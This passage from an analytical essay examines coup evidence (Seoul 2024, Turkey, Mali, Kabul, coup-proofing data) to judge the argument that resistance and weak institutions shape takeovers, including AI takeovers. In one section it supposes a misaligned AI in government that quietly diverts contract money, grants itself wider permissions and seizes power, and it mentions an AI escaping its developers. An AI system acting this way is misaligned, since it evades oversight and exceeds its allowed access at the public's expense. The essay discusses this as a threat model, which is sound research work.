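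Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. A military decree then banned all political activity, including parliament's. Police blocked the gates of the National Assembly, and lawmakers climbed over the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke in through the windows, while parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn.

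The refusals became known later, mostly through testimony. General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not obey. Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had received a similar order and had told his reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he had declined to help round up politicians.

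The people in these accounts delayed or did as little as they could, but none of them turned their weapons on the president. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, concluded that parliament had managed to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. That conclusion is close to the first premise, and the court had heard many of the witnesses. Even so, the timing was tight, and the soldiers' reluctance might not have been enough if they had arrived an hour earlier.

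The courts are still dealing with the consequences:

- In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, and the prosecutors are asking for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports.
- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the martial law proclamation and used presidential guards to resist his own arrest, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.
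- In November 2026 the same court made final his acquittal on a charge of lying at the former prime minister's trial, which Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026) covers.
- On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another of his sentences from 30 years to 23. It concerned drones that he had sent over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) recounts.

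These sentences might make later officers more willing to refuse. In the captain's terms, they increase the punishment for joining a coup that fails. But they don't deter an officer who expects the coup to succeed, because the plotters would then choose the judges.

### Bad planning and captured leaders

People also refuse in coups that succeed, so three failures in which people refused can't show that refusal causes failure. Hale describes a successful coup and a failed one in Turkey within two years. In May 1960 the chief of the general staff was firmly loyal to the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. The plotters arrested him and the president, took over the strategic points in Ankara before dawn, and caught Menderes later that day. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had crucial units in the capital and for a while seemed ready to take the presidential complex. But the chief of staff and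 most of the army were still free to oppose him, and Aydemir backed down to avoid a civil war.

The first group appears to have planned better. According to Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016), a junta must keep the plot secret, control transport and communications, arrest or otherwise neutralise the government's leaders, and finish before opponents can organise. By this standard, the plotters in Berlin, Moscow and Seoul were careless. Kapp let the cabinet drive away, the Soviet plotters left Yeltsin at large, and Yoon's soldiers arrived after the lawmakers had begun to gather.

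Some of this was incompetence, especially in Yeltsin's case. But some of what looks like poor planning afterwards was people refusing to carry out the plan. When the German ministers reached Dresden, the local general had instructions from Berlin to detain them but didn't. If the testimony from Seoul is accurate, Yoon tried to have politicians arrested, but the people he asked would not help.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) is the best test of the rival view. It examines what happened to the country's leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. With other factors held at typical values, the plotters had about an 84 per cent chance of success if they captured the leader and about 25 per cent if they didn't. That gap is wider than the gap Singh found between generals and sergeants, and it remained after allowing for whether a general led the coup.

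In 1960, rebels in Saigon seized the broadcasting stations and closed the airport, but President Diem's guards kept them out of the palace until two loyal divisions arrived. In 1975, President Mujib of Bangladesh had a militia of 30,000 but no presidential guard. Junior officers reached his house at dawn and killed him, and the militia surrendered. Across the dataset, a presidential guard, one form of counterbalancing, was associated with a lower chance of capture, about 28 per cent rather than 56.

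Capturing the leader clearly matters, but it isn't a complete alternative to resistance as an explanation, because capture can itself depend on whether the leader's guards resist. Diem escaped capture because his guards fought, whereas the National Guard stayed passive when Malian soldiers took President Keïta in 2020. Matthews also argues that capturing a leader works largely by demoralising everyone else, especially if the plotters make him resign on television, which is the mechanism Singh describes. The size of the effect is uncertain because Matthews counted a leader as captured if the rebels held him at any point during the attempt, so some captures may have happened because the coup was already winning. Capture isn't sufficient either, since the Moscow plotters held Gorbachev from the first day and still failed.

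The premise therefore holds in a modified form. Resistance often decides whether a coup already under way succeeds, but the resisters may be anyone whose cooperation the plotters need, and what they do depends heavily on what they expect others to do. Good planning can also stop them from acting at all.

### When plotters choose their moment

All of this evidence comes from coups that somebody decided to attempt. In *When Coups Win*, the economist Francesco Capozza (2026) thinks this changes what success rates mean. Plotters wait until their chances are good enough to justify the risk of execution. The success rate then measures how much risk they will accept, and is a poor measure of the strength of the governments they attack.

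In the toy model, plotters attempt a coup once their chance of success reaches L/(G + L), where G is the gain from winning and L is the loss from failing. If they always strike as soon as they reach this threshold, the share of attempts that succeed will settle at L/(G + L), however strong the resistance. A success rate of one half would mean that plotters value winning about as much as they fear losing.

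In a hypothetical comparison of ten weak countries and ten strong ones over 50 years, plotters in both groups wait until they have an even chance of success. They get that chance often in the weak countries, where they make 40 attempts and succeed in 20, but rarely in the strong ones, where they make four and succeed in two. The weak countries therefore have ten times as many successful coups, although the success rate is 50 per cent in both groups. Someone who compared only the success rates might conclude that weakness makes no difference.

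The claim that weakness "predicts successful coups" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that weak countries suffer more successful coups per year, or that a given attempt is more likely to succeed in a weak country. The two are connected:

Chance of a successful coup in a year = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

In the example, the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 8 per cent in weak countries and 0.8 per cent in strong ones. Half of the attempts succeed in both groups, so the yearly chance of a successful coup is 4 per cent in weak countries and 0.4 per cent in strong ones. All of the difference comes from how often coups are attempted. A study that finds no link between a country's weakness and the share of attempts that succeed therefore doesn't refute the argument from coups. Similarly, a study that finds more successful coups in weak countries doesn't show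 that their defenders resisted less once a coup began.

Capozza's account also suggests that the gap between ranks in Singh's figures could come from generals' caution as well as their power to persuade. A general has a comfortable life to lose, so he may wait for better odds than a sergeant would. For the insiders in Albrecht et al.'s data to strike only when their chance of success reached 76 per cent, failure would have to hurt them about three times as much as victory would please them. Outsiders who struck at 29 per cent would care more about winning than about losing.

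The totals on Powell and Thyne's list give Capozza some support. Attempts fell from about seven and a half a year up to 2010 to fewer than three a year since, while the success rate stayed close to one half, as Capozza's model would predict. In 2018, Hale thought that the share of successes had risen as coups became rarer, because plotters had learned to prepare better. The long averages don't show much of a rise, but the roughly 39 attempts since 2010 are too few to rule one out, and the averages could hide swings in both directions.

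However, plotters are unlikely to time their attempts as precisely as the model requires. Many act in a hurry because they have heard they are about to be arrested, or because the president has gone abroad. Their chances of success may then be well above or below the level at which they would have chosen to act. The large effect of capturing the leader also suggests that the outcome is still largely undecided when the shooting starts. Matthews tried to correct for plotters choosing when to act, and the main results held up.

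Any test therefore has to include attempts as well as outcomes, and researchers have begun to model the two together. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years, or about one attempt for every 25 years of a country's history. In the other 24, plotters may have wanted power but expected to lose, or nobody may have been plotting. The related dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* estimates attempts and outcomes jointly and finds that the expected chance of success affects whether anyone tries. The argument from coups needs this link because it means that strong resistance can prevent coups that never enter the records.

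But attempts also depend on how badly people want power. A poor country may have more coup attempts because its army won't defend the government, or because its officers are underpaid and the presidency is the only route to wealth. Only the first reason would support the argument. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) tries to estimate separately how desirable a coup is, how strong the government is and how good the plotters' information is, but the separation depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the coup record alone. The results also depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. By 2016 scholars had proposed about a hundred causes of coups without agreeing on a standard way to test them, and *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (2016) ran more than three million versions of the analysis to find out which of 66 candidate causes held up across them.

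## Weak state institutions and the overthrow of governments

The second premise implies that weak institutions make a government easier to overthrow. If so, countries with weak institutions should have more coups than otherwise similar countries. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, which uses millions of models, is a useful place to start testing this.

### Which causes of coups hold up

A factor that predicts coups in one study often stops predicting them when another researcher adds a few different variables. An extreme bounds analysis checks for this by estimating the link between one factor, such as riots, and coups thousands of times, each time alongside a different combination of other factors. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* applies this method to 465 coup attempts, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every model includes income per head, economic growth, democracy,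 whether the country has had a coup before, and how long ago. The study then adds the factor under test and up to three others, in every possible combination, which gives more than 20,000 models per factor.

The study ran its full analysis twice, first comparing countries within the same region and then comparing each country only with itself at other times. The scores below show how consistently the estimates for a factor pointed in one direction, from 0.5 (no consistent direction) to 1 (complete agreement). The study treats scores above 0.9 as robust.

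| Factor | Compared within a region | Compared within one country over time |
|---|---|---|
| Past coup | 0.997 | 0.678 |
| Government crises | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Slow economic growth | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Political purges | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Insecure property rights | 0.915 | 0.952 |
| Income per head | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Democracy | 0.616 | 0.526 |

Only eight of the 59 proposed causes outside the basic model passed the test in the regional comparison. Poverty, which some scholars consider almost a precondition for coups, failed both times, as did every characteristic of the armed forces. The test is strict, though, so a factor that fails it may still matter.

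A past coup was the most consistent predictor in the regional comparison. This might be because a coup damages the institutions that could have stopped the next one, which would support the argument. But some countries may have been prone to coups all along, in which case the first coup would predict the second without causing it. Comparing each country with itself over time should separate these explanations, and the link disappeared in that comparison. However, the comparison could easily miss a real effect, because a country can go from having no past coup to having one only once.

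Of the factors on the list, insecure property rights come closest to measuring weak institutions, and they passed both times. The study explains this mainly by motive. Controlling a government is worth more when it can take whatever it likes, and owners who feel threatened may support its removal. That could produce more coup attempts without making anyone less willing to resist them. The study also covers only whether people attempt coups, not whether they succeed, and none of its 66 factors measures whether officials get their jobs on merit or apply the rules impartially.

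### Political appointees and pre-emptive coups

A civil service full of political appointees might provoke a coup by frightening the opposition. *Meritocratic administration and democratic stability* (Cornell and Lapuente, 2014) argues that when many officials will lose their jobs if their party loses an election, the government has a strong incentive to stay in office by any means, and it may use the state to reward its supporters at everyone else's expense. Opponents who expect this may turn to the army before it happens. A government that can't hire and fire officials as it pleases is less of a threat, so its opponents can accept losing an election and wait for the next one.

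Cornell and Lapuente illustrate this with two democracies that had politicised administrations, Spain from 1876 to 1936 and Venezuela from 1958 to 1998, and one that kept a merit-based administration, Spain after 1975. Comparing the two periods in Spain rules out some rival explanations, but not wealth, because the country was far richer by 1975. Merit recruitment also did not prevent a coup attempt in Spain. In February 1981 armed Civil Guards stormed the parliament and held its members overnight, and the attempt collapsed after the king ordered the army to oppose it.

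*Civil War Spain versus Swedish Harmony* examines why class conflict in the 1930s ended in civil war in Spain but in a settlement in Sweden. Both countries industrialised late, grew fast and had some of the worst social conflict in Europe. Swedish officials answered to the Crown, parliament had little say over them, and the country built an impartial, merit-based civil service. Spain was more liberal on average, but its politicians handed out posts as patronage, and successive governments could put their policies above the law. When a left-wing government violated property rights on a large scale in 1936, middle-class Spaniards who had shown little enthusiasm for fascism backed Franco's military rebellion. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differed in many other ways, and Spain already had a long history of military revolts.

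These accounts explain why people might want a coup, but they don't show that officials or soldiers in a politicised state are worse at resisting one, which is what the premise requires.

Venezuela is an awkward case for the premise because both coup attempts there in 1992 failed, despite the politicised administration. *The Crisis in Venezuelan Civil-Military Relations* (2022) attributes the failures to civilian politicians, who had kept the officer corps fragmented after 1958. Singh instead blamed the garbled message from Chávez's side. The two explanations are compatible, since divided officers are harder to coordinate. Chávez then won the presidency in the 1998 election and weakened the checks on it from inside, and Venezuela's democracy did not survive his government.

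Ecuador comes closer to what people fear from delegation, because its government had lost expertise. During the 1990s poorly qualified appointees passed through the senior ranks, skilled staff left, and the bank regulators, who knew little about earlier problems, could not contain a banking crisis at the end of the decade. As inflation and unemployment rose sharply, an indigenous movement organised mass protests, and junior officers joined it in toppling President Jamil Mahuad in January 2000. South Korea had a similar crisis in 1997 and 1998, but its competent financial officials warned President Kim Dae-jung about the insolvent banks and advised him on buying up their bad loans.

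*Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown* (2018) studies democracies around the world between 1903 and 2010 and finds that economic crises were less likely to bring down those with good bureaucracies. The crises were no shorter in those countries, but they led to fewer anti-government protests. Good officials therefore seem to have helped before anyone attempted a coup, by preventing anger that plotters could have exploited.

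### Takeovers by incumbents and by outsiders

In the 1960s and 1970s, democracies were usually overthrown by soldiers or other people outside the government. Presidents and prime ministers already in office have caused most recent breakdowns. A strong civil service might be a good defence against one of these threats but useless against the other, and a study that combined them could not show this.

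Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning (2025) published the most direct test of this, which Kelemen and Knutsen summarise in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (2026). The data go back to 1789 and come mainly from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which thousands of experts score countries on their political institutions. The researchers measured administrative capacity using scores for merit-based appointment, rigorous and impartial administration, public-sector corruption, and clear laws with predictable enforcement. They measured coercive capacity using the share of its territory that a state controls and the number of soldiers per head. They then analysed democracies that fell to their own governments separately from those that fell to anyone else.

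Incumbent leaders were less likely to overthrow democracies with high administrative capacity, and this result held across many versions of the analysis. Administrative capacity made no detectable difference to the risk of overthrow by outsiders such as military plotters. Coercive capacity made no detectable difference to either risk.

| | Breakdown led by the incumbent | Breakdown led by others |
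|---|---|---|
| High administrative capacity | Lower risk | No effect found |
| High coercive capacity | No effect found | No effect found |

The result for outsiders counts against the argument from coups. If weak administration made coups more frequent or easier, the effect should appear in this test, even though plotters choose when to act. The effect may still exist but be too small to detect, since few democracies break down in any year. The test also leaves out failed coups and coups against dictators, which make up much of Powell and Thyne's list.

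*Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, by Nair, Slater and Smith, argues that recent democratic breakdowns began with weak states rather than with conflict between rich and poor. In its sample of 139 countries between 1972 and 2007, military coups were less common where taxes redistributed more. This would make sense if only a strong state can tax the rich, but it is a correlation, and the ability to collect taxes is not the same as an impartial civil service.

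An earlier analysis, Andersen and Doucette's *State First?*, suggests how much good administration might help democracies survive. It used V-Dem data on 119 countries from 1789 to 2015 and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how rigorously and impartially officials applied the law. Countries that scored 0.3 higher when they first became democracies later had a yearly risk of democratic breakdown about 1.8 percentage points lower, with income, oil dependence and control of territory held constant.

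A democracy with a 3 per cent risk of breaking down each year would have about a 46 per cent chance of breaking down at some point in 20 years. Reducing the yearly risk to 1.2 per cent would reduce that chance to about 21 per cent.

Control of territory also seemed to protect democracies at first, but the effect faded once Andersen and Doucette added the other variables. They expected impartial officials to discourage both coups and takeovers by incumbents, and they counted all democratic breakdowns together. Given the 2025 results, much of the benefit they found from impartial officials may have come from preventing takeovers by incumbents.

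### Finland, Czechoslovakia and Germany

Germany had a famously professional civil service when its democracy collapsed in 1933. *The Limits of Meritocracy in Stabilizing Democracy* (Andersen, 2021) compares Germany with Finland and Czechoslovakia, which also recruited officials on merit and had emerged from empires at the end of the First World War. Their democracies survived the Depression, although Nazi Germany destroyed Czechoslovakia's in 1938 and 1939.

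Andersen thinks that what officials do matters more than how they got their jobs. Impartial officials protect the losers of an election from discrimination, which gives the opposition less reason to rebel or stage a coup. Effective officials carry out the policies people voted for, so the winners can see that elections change things and have less reason to follow a demagogue.

Finland came close to authoritarian rule. Its president, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, was attracted to the idea and faced a powerful far-right movement, the Lapua. In Estonia and Latvia, leaders in a similar position seized full power. Svinhufvud did not, which Andersen attributes partly to an administration that could contain the Lapua by ordinary means. Senior civil servants also sat with ministers on the council that planned economic policy, and both left and right trusted them to broker compromises there, even though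 the country had fought a civil war less than two decades earlier. The evidence from Czechoslovakia is weaker because its party leaders were unusually willing to compromise anyway.

In Germany, the Social Democrats kept the old imperial officials in 1919 because they needed their expertise to rebuild the country. Many of these officials were conservatives who disliked the republic. Germany had adopted an eight-hour working day after the war, but the responsible ministries did nothing to stop employers from lengthening it again. Officials consulted business and the churches but excluded the unions, and judges were lenient towards right-wing extremists. Voters who had supported the republic concluded that electing a government changed very little, and many of them turned to the Nazis. In March 1933 Hitler, already chancellor, obtained the power to make laws without parliament.

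Germany's officials had refused to work for Kapp in 1920, but most of them kept working under Hitler, whom the president had lawfully appointed. Officials independent enough to obstruct a usurper can also obstruct an elected government, and neither their expertise nor their job security determines which they will do.

Differences in the severity of the slump complicate the comparison. Between 1931 and 1932, income per head fell by 7.9 per cent in Germany, 4.6 per cent in Czechoslovakia and 1.2 per cent in Finland. German democracy might have survived a milder slump despite its officials. Andersen, like Cornell and Lapuente, also expects impartiality to prevent coups, whereas the 2025 study found that impartial, merit-based administration protected democracies only against incumbents. The statistics may be too crude to settle the disagreement, because no long-running measure separates impartial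 officials from effective ones.

### Does weak administration come first?

Leaders who want to escape checks on their power have good reason to weaken the civil service. Rutgers SPAA's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* (2026) summarises a study by David Ibáñez and Ricardo Bello-Gómez of 85 countries between 1996 and 2022. As democracy declined, so did merit-based hiring and impartial administration. Most of the damage came early, as mild democratic erosion became more serious.

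This makes the link between weak administration and breakdown harder to interpret. Suppose a president takes office in year one, replaces the senior officials in year two and rigs an election in year six. The data would show weak administration four years before democracy broke down, although the president caused both. The purge may have been a necessary step in his plan, in which case protecting the officials would have helped. Or he might have been able to rig the election anyway, and purged them because he could. Many studies predict breakdown from the strength of the administration a year earlier, but a one-year lag does little to solve this problem when a takeover lasts several years.

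Andersen and Doucette partly avoid the problem by measuring the quality of a country's administration at its first transition to democracy, before any elected leader could damage it. A later breakdown can't have affected that score, but something else, such as widespread education, could have improved both the civil service and the prospects for democracy.

They also tried an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Using the rules by which families inherited land before industrialisation as the instrument gave similar results. But it is doubtful that these rules influenced democracy only through the quality of officials, because they also affected how equally people owned land. Andersen wrote a year later that no good instrument exists for isolating the effect of merit recruitment.

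Country-level data have further limits. V-Dem's scores are expert judgements, and an expert who knows that a democracy collapsed in 1933 may unconsciously give its officials lower scores for 1930. A national average can also hide problems in the one office that matters, since a country could have excellent schools and courts while a handful of loyalists control the election commission.

The scores are particularly hard to extend to AI because they measure how officials apply the rules, and an AI system might apply them very well. If a ministry gave its casework to an AI system that took no bribes and treated every applicant alike, the ministry's impartiality score should rise. But whether the ministry could still obstruct a president who wanted to abuse it would depend on how the system responded to his improper orders. No country in these datasets has had such a civil service, so the historical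 link between impartiality and survival might not carry over.

### Would an AI takeover come from inside?

There is much better evidence that strong institutions protect a country from takeovers by members of its government than from overthrows by anyone else. A colonel who stages a coup counts as an outsider here because he is not a member of the government, even though he works for the state.

Officials may find it easier to stop a president who dismantles democracy gradually than a colonel who stages a coup, because the president needs their help for years. He needs tax inspectors to harass the opposition's donors, regulators to close newspapers and clerks to remove voters from the register. Each of them can refuse, delay or keep a record that a court might later read. A colonel can take the capital without them. He will need officials afterwards, but by then he may have soldiers to force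 them to obey.

The evidence is therefore most relevant to an AI-enabled coup by a sitting president or prime minister. A leader who used AI to do what officials would refuse to do would remove the protection that seems to have worked best. But the data give little reason to think that a better civil service would prevent a coup by a general or the head of an AI company. The same is true of an attack from outside the government by an AI system that had escaped from its developer's computers.

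A misaligned AI system that already did much of a government's work would partly resemble an incumbent, because people had given it access that it could misuse through steps that looked routine. For example, a system that managed public contracts might steer a little more money each month towards companies it controlled, and approve its own requests for wider permissions. Competent officials with the authority to question those decisions would be a serious obstacle. They might find the system easier to stop than a president, because it would not have won an election and would have no legal right to their obedience.

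In other ways, an AI system would resemble the civil service of Weimar Germany more than a president. Ministers relied on civil servants for expertise they could not easily replace, and the civil servants used this reliance to pursue their own aims. Giving the civil service more independence would have increased the danger, because the civil service was its source.

Historically, good administration has helped against leaders who take power in stages, whereas the argument from coups concerns a takeover that ends with a sudden seizure. An AI system that spent two years widening its own permissions before seizing power would give officials many chances to notice and object. If it did its job faultlessly until the takeover, as in Christiano's story, officials would have nothing to refuse until then, and its position would be closer to the colonel's.

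## Weakened armed forces: what they can and cannot stop

A colonel needs soldiers to take a capital, and other soldiers are usually best placed to stop him. The second premise implies that they become worse at this as their army decays. However, armies also cause most of the overthrows that they might prevent. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell, 2017) cites data on more than 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means. Coups removed more of them than all other means combined, and over five times as many as rebellions, the next most common. Decay may therefore also make an army less of a threat to the government.

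### The protection dilemma

Any army that can beat rebels and keep out foreign invaders can also overthrow its own government. Erica De Bruin describes this dilemma in *Coup-Proofing for Dummies* (2014), an article on Iraq. Rulers tend to fear their own army more than a foreign one, because a coup may get them killed, while a lost battle rarely does.

Although the United States had just fought a great power, its founders chose to keep its army weak. According to *Coups and Conflict* (Powell, 2012), they had cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War. They soon reduced it to 80 privates and a few officers, who guarded the stores at two forts.

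After taking power in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1965, Mobutu Sese Seko modernised the army and sent hundreds of officers to military schools in the West. In 1966 the high command, newly confident, made him dismiss his prime minister. Mobutu then reversed course. He promoted officers by ethnicity, let military spending shift from training to patronage, and created so many rival guards and brigades that by 1980 Zaire's forces were among the most divided in the world. No coup ever removed him. But in October 1996 rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda attacked in the east, and they crossed the whole country in about seven months while most of his army looted and fled.

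Rulers can also try to keep an army both strong and content by spending more on it. According to Powell's journal article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, well-funded soldiers should in theory be less willing to attempt a coup but more able to carry one out. The dissertation tested both predictions on 151 countries between 1962 and 2008, using a model that estimates whether anyone attempts a coup and then whether the attempt succeeds.

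The data supported only the claim about willingness. The yearly chance of a coup attempt fell from 3.3 per cent in a country with low military spending per soldier (the 20th percentile) to 1.9 per cent in one with high spending (the 80th). But attempts against governments that spent more per soldier were less likely to succeed, not more. Armies with more tanks and armoured vehicles also attempted fewer coups, but their equipment made no detectable difference to whether the coups succeeded.

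Foreign training may raise the risk of a coup, unlike higher pay, which gives officers something to lose. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* links American training of foreign soldiers to more coup attempts and a higher chance of success, in countries where few civilian institutions can balance the army. A foreign staff course may give an officer skills and contacts that he can use against his president.

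These estimates are less secure than they look, because *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* found no feature of the armed forces that robustly predicted coup attempts. Powell's own results also changed with the choice of variables. National income made no difference to coup attempts when the model included spending per soldier, but it appeared to matter when Powell removed that variable. Rich countries may therefore have fewer coups partly because they can afford to keep their soldiers happy, which would not protect them against an AI system, since it isn't paid.

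### Dividing the armed forces

Mobutu's other method was counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military so that no one force can seize power unopposed. De Bruin said in an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, that these forces must answer to the ruler separately from the military chain of command. They must also be near the palaces and ministries that plotters would need to capture, so a border patrol hundreds of miles away is little use.

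De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. To test this, De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to build a dataset of 375 state security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It records who commands each force, how it is equipped and where it is stationed.

In De Bruin's 2014 article, about 40 per cent of coup attempts succeeded on average, compared with 21 per cent in countries with three or more overlapping forces and 14 per cent where ethnicity or party also tied those forces to the ruler. These are simple success rates, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. Powell's dissertation adjusts for some of those differences and still finds a large effect. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of counterbalancing lowered an attempt's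 estimated chance of success from 69 to 36 per cent.

There are two plausible reasons for this. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate with officers in separate forces, whom they seldom meet. Or the guards may resist because a new ruler would probably disband or demote them. De Bruin looked for both in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, reports that the threat of resistance mattered much more than difficulty coordinating. In Venezuela in 2002, for example, Hugo Chávez's presidential guard drove the coup leaders out of the palace.

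The captain who heard the radio broadcast stood to lose 10 by picking the losing side and gain 2 by staying loyal, so he joined if the coup's chance of success (q) was above 60 per cent. Now suppose he belongs to a guard that the plotters intend to disband, so he would lose 6 even if he joined them and they won. Joining is worth −6q − 10(1 − q) and staying loyal is still worth 2 − 10q. He therefore joins only if q is above 12/14, or about 86 per cent, so a confident broadcast would have to be far more convincing to win him over.

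This is good evidence for the first premise because it shows resistance defeating coups. It also suggests that a ruler can create resistance by giving an armed group something to lose, whether or not its members admire the government.

However, counterbalancing does not seem to discourage coup attempts. De Bruin finds no fewer attempts against rulers who counterbalance, and more in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Soldiers resent losing money and recruits to a rival force. In the 1960s, regular armies overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had built up a presidential guard, and President Modibo Keïta of Mali, who had built up a popular militia. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba relied on armed police and survived.

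Across the dataset, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and armed police had no clear effect. Nkrumah's fall therefore fits the general pattern poorly. De Bruin also acknowledges that the causation may run the other way, because a president who expects a coup has good reason to create a new guard.

Resistance can also turn a quick coup into a long war. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but another in 1965 became a civil war. De Bruin finds that such escalation is more likely where an armed counterweight exists.

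Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, studied the years from 1975 to 1999 and found that dividing the armed forces affected the likelihood of coup attempts. Attempts were least likely where there were about two equally strong organisations, and more likely where there was only one or where there were many. They found no robust effect on whether attempts succeeded. Both results conflict with De Bruin's, perhaps because Böhmelt and Pilster counted every organisation able to fight on land, while she looked for forces placed to intercept a coup.

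Jerg Gutmann, an economist who worked on *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, wished De Bruin's book had compared the rival measures directly. His own research left him doubtful that counterbalancing prevents coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated precautions help rulers stay in office longer but leave the underlying risk high.

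The evidence that counterweights help defeat coups is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deter coups. It also comes from particular countries. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that the book concerns military coups in places where norms against them are weaker than in the United States.

### The cost in battle

The measures that protect a ruler from the army tend to make the army worse at fighting. Rulers promote loyal officers over able ones, move commanders before they can get to know their troops, and split the chain of command. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) adds that counterbalancing diverts resources from the regular forces, and cites Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), who found that counterbalancing made armies less effective in combat. Several other researchers, including Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge (2017), reached similar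 conclusions about coup-proofing in general.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows how protecting a ruler against coups can weaken an army. Saddam restricted training, kept units from communicating with one another and used spies to watch his officers. His army performed badly in the early years of the war with Iran. When Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad, he became more afraid of losing the war than of a coup. He dropped nearly all of these restrictions, enlarged the Republican Guard, which had mainly protected him against coups, and sent it to the front. Iraq's forces improved markedly. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries because the country and the ruler stayed the same, although chemical weapons and a good deal of foreign help may also explain part of the improvement.

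From 2007, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki took direct control of Iraq's special forces, replaced experienced commanders with loyalists and purged dozens of intelligence officers. By 2010, so many different uniforms were in use that soldiers at checkpoints often did not know who they were letting through, according to one police commander. In June 2014, up to 30,000 Iraqi soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters.

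Powell points out that every numerical measure of military strength would have favoured the Iraqi army. One of the divisions that collapsed looked modern and, on paper, had far more men and weapons than its enemy. Maliki also had about 10,000 well-trained special forces. That August, while coup rumours spread and the Islamic State held much of the north, he deployed elite troops around Baghdad to protect his own position.

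Iraq fits a wider pattern. Among authoritarian governments between 1971 and 2011, Powell finds that heavy coup-proofing made civil war considerably more likely when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when it was low. This is probably because rulers who fear a coup keep their best troops at home.

### Mali, 2012

Mali's army began fighting Tuareg separatists in January 2012, many of whom had come back from Libya with weapons after Muammar Gaddafi's fall. Islamist groups soon joined the fighting. The army was short of equipment and ammunition, and one garrison in the north ran out of bullets before the rebels overran it. The troops complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré would not give them the means to fight, but he denied this.

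On 21 March soldiers mutinied at a base near the capital, Bamako. The government tried to calm them, but within hours the mutiny had turned into a coup, apparently without much planning. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who had received some of his military training from the United States, became the leader. Touré had been due to step down after an election five weeks later. In the confusion the rebels took the north's three main towns in three days, and eventually held nearly half the country.

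Mali's army had lost supplies, competent leadership and any trust in its commanders over roughly the decade of Touré's presidency. The soldiers knew this, and their families had protested in the streets weeks before the coup. Foreign governments were slower to see it because Mali had held regular elections for twenty years and many of them considered it a model for West Africa. Commentators later tended to blame the coup for the army's defeats, although the defeats had started before it.

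The neglected army was too weak to hold towns in the desert but strong enough to capture a palace a short drive away. Touré's guards got him out safely but could not keep him in office. Neglect also gave the soldiers a reason to attack, and this may be a general pattern. Leon finds in *Loyalty for Sale?* that coups are more likely where military spending is a relatively small share of national income, and that spending rises more after successful coups than after failed ones.

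### Kabul, 2021

Afghanistan's army had mostly stopped existing by the time the Taliban reached Kabul on 15 August 2021, only nine days after the first provincial capital fell. It collapsed without turning on the president. On paper, the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, on whom the United States had spent more than $80 billion over two decades.

Many of the soldiers on Afghanistan's payroll did not exist. Khalid Payenda, who was finance minister until days before the collapse, later said that most of the names were fake and that commanders had pocketed the wages. Corruption of this kind seems to weaken governments more widely. Goel and Nelson, in *Does Military Spending Stabilize or Destabilize Governments?*, find that corruption was consistently associated with government fragility across more than 150 countries between 2006 and 2023, while the link with military spending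 was inconsistent.

The real soldiers had often fought hard, and at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war. But the Americans had built an army that depended on American air strikes, intelligence and mechanics. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave, and over the following eighteen months it withdrew most of that support. Outposts ran short of food and ammunition because supply aircraft could no longer fly often enough. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists. The Taliban offered money and safe passage to units that surrendered, and each surrender gave the remaining units more reason to do the same.

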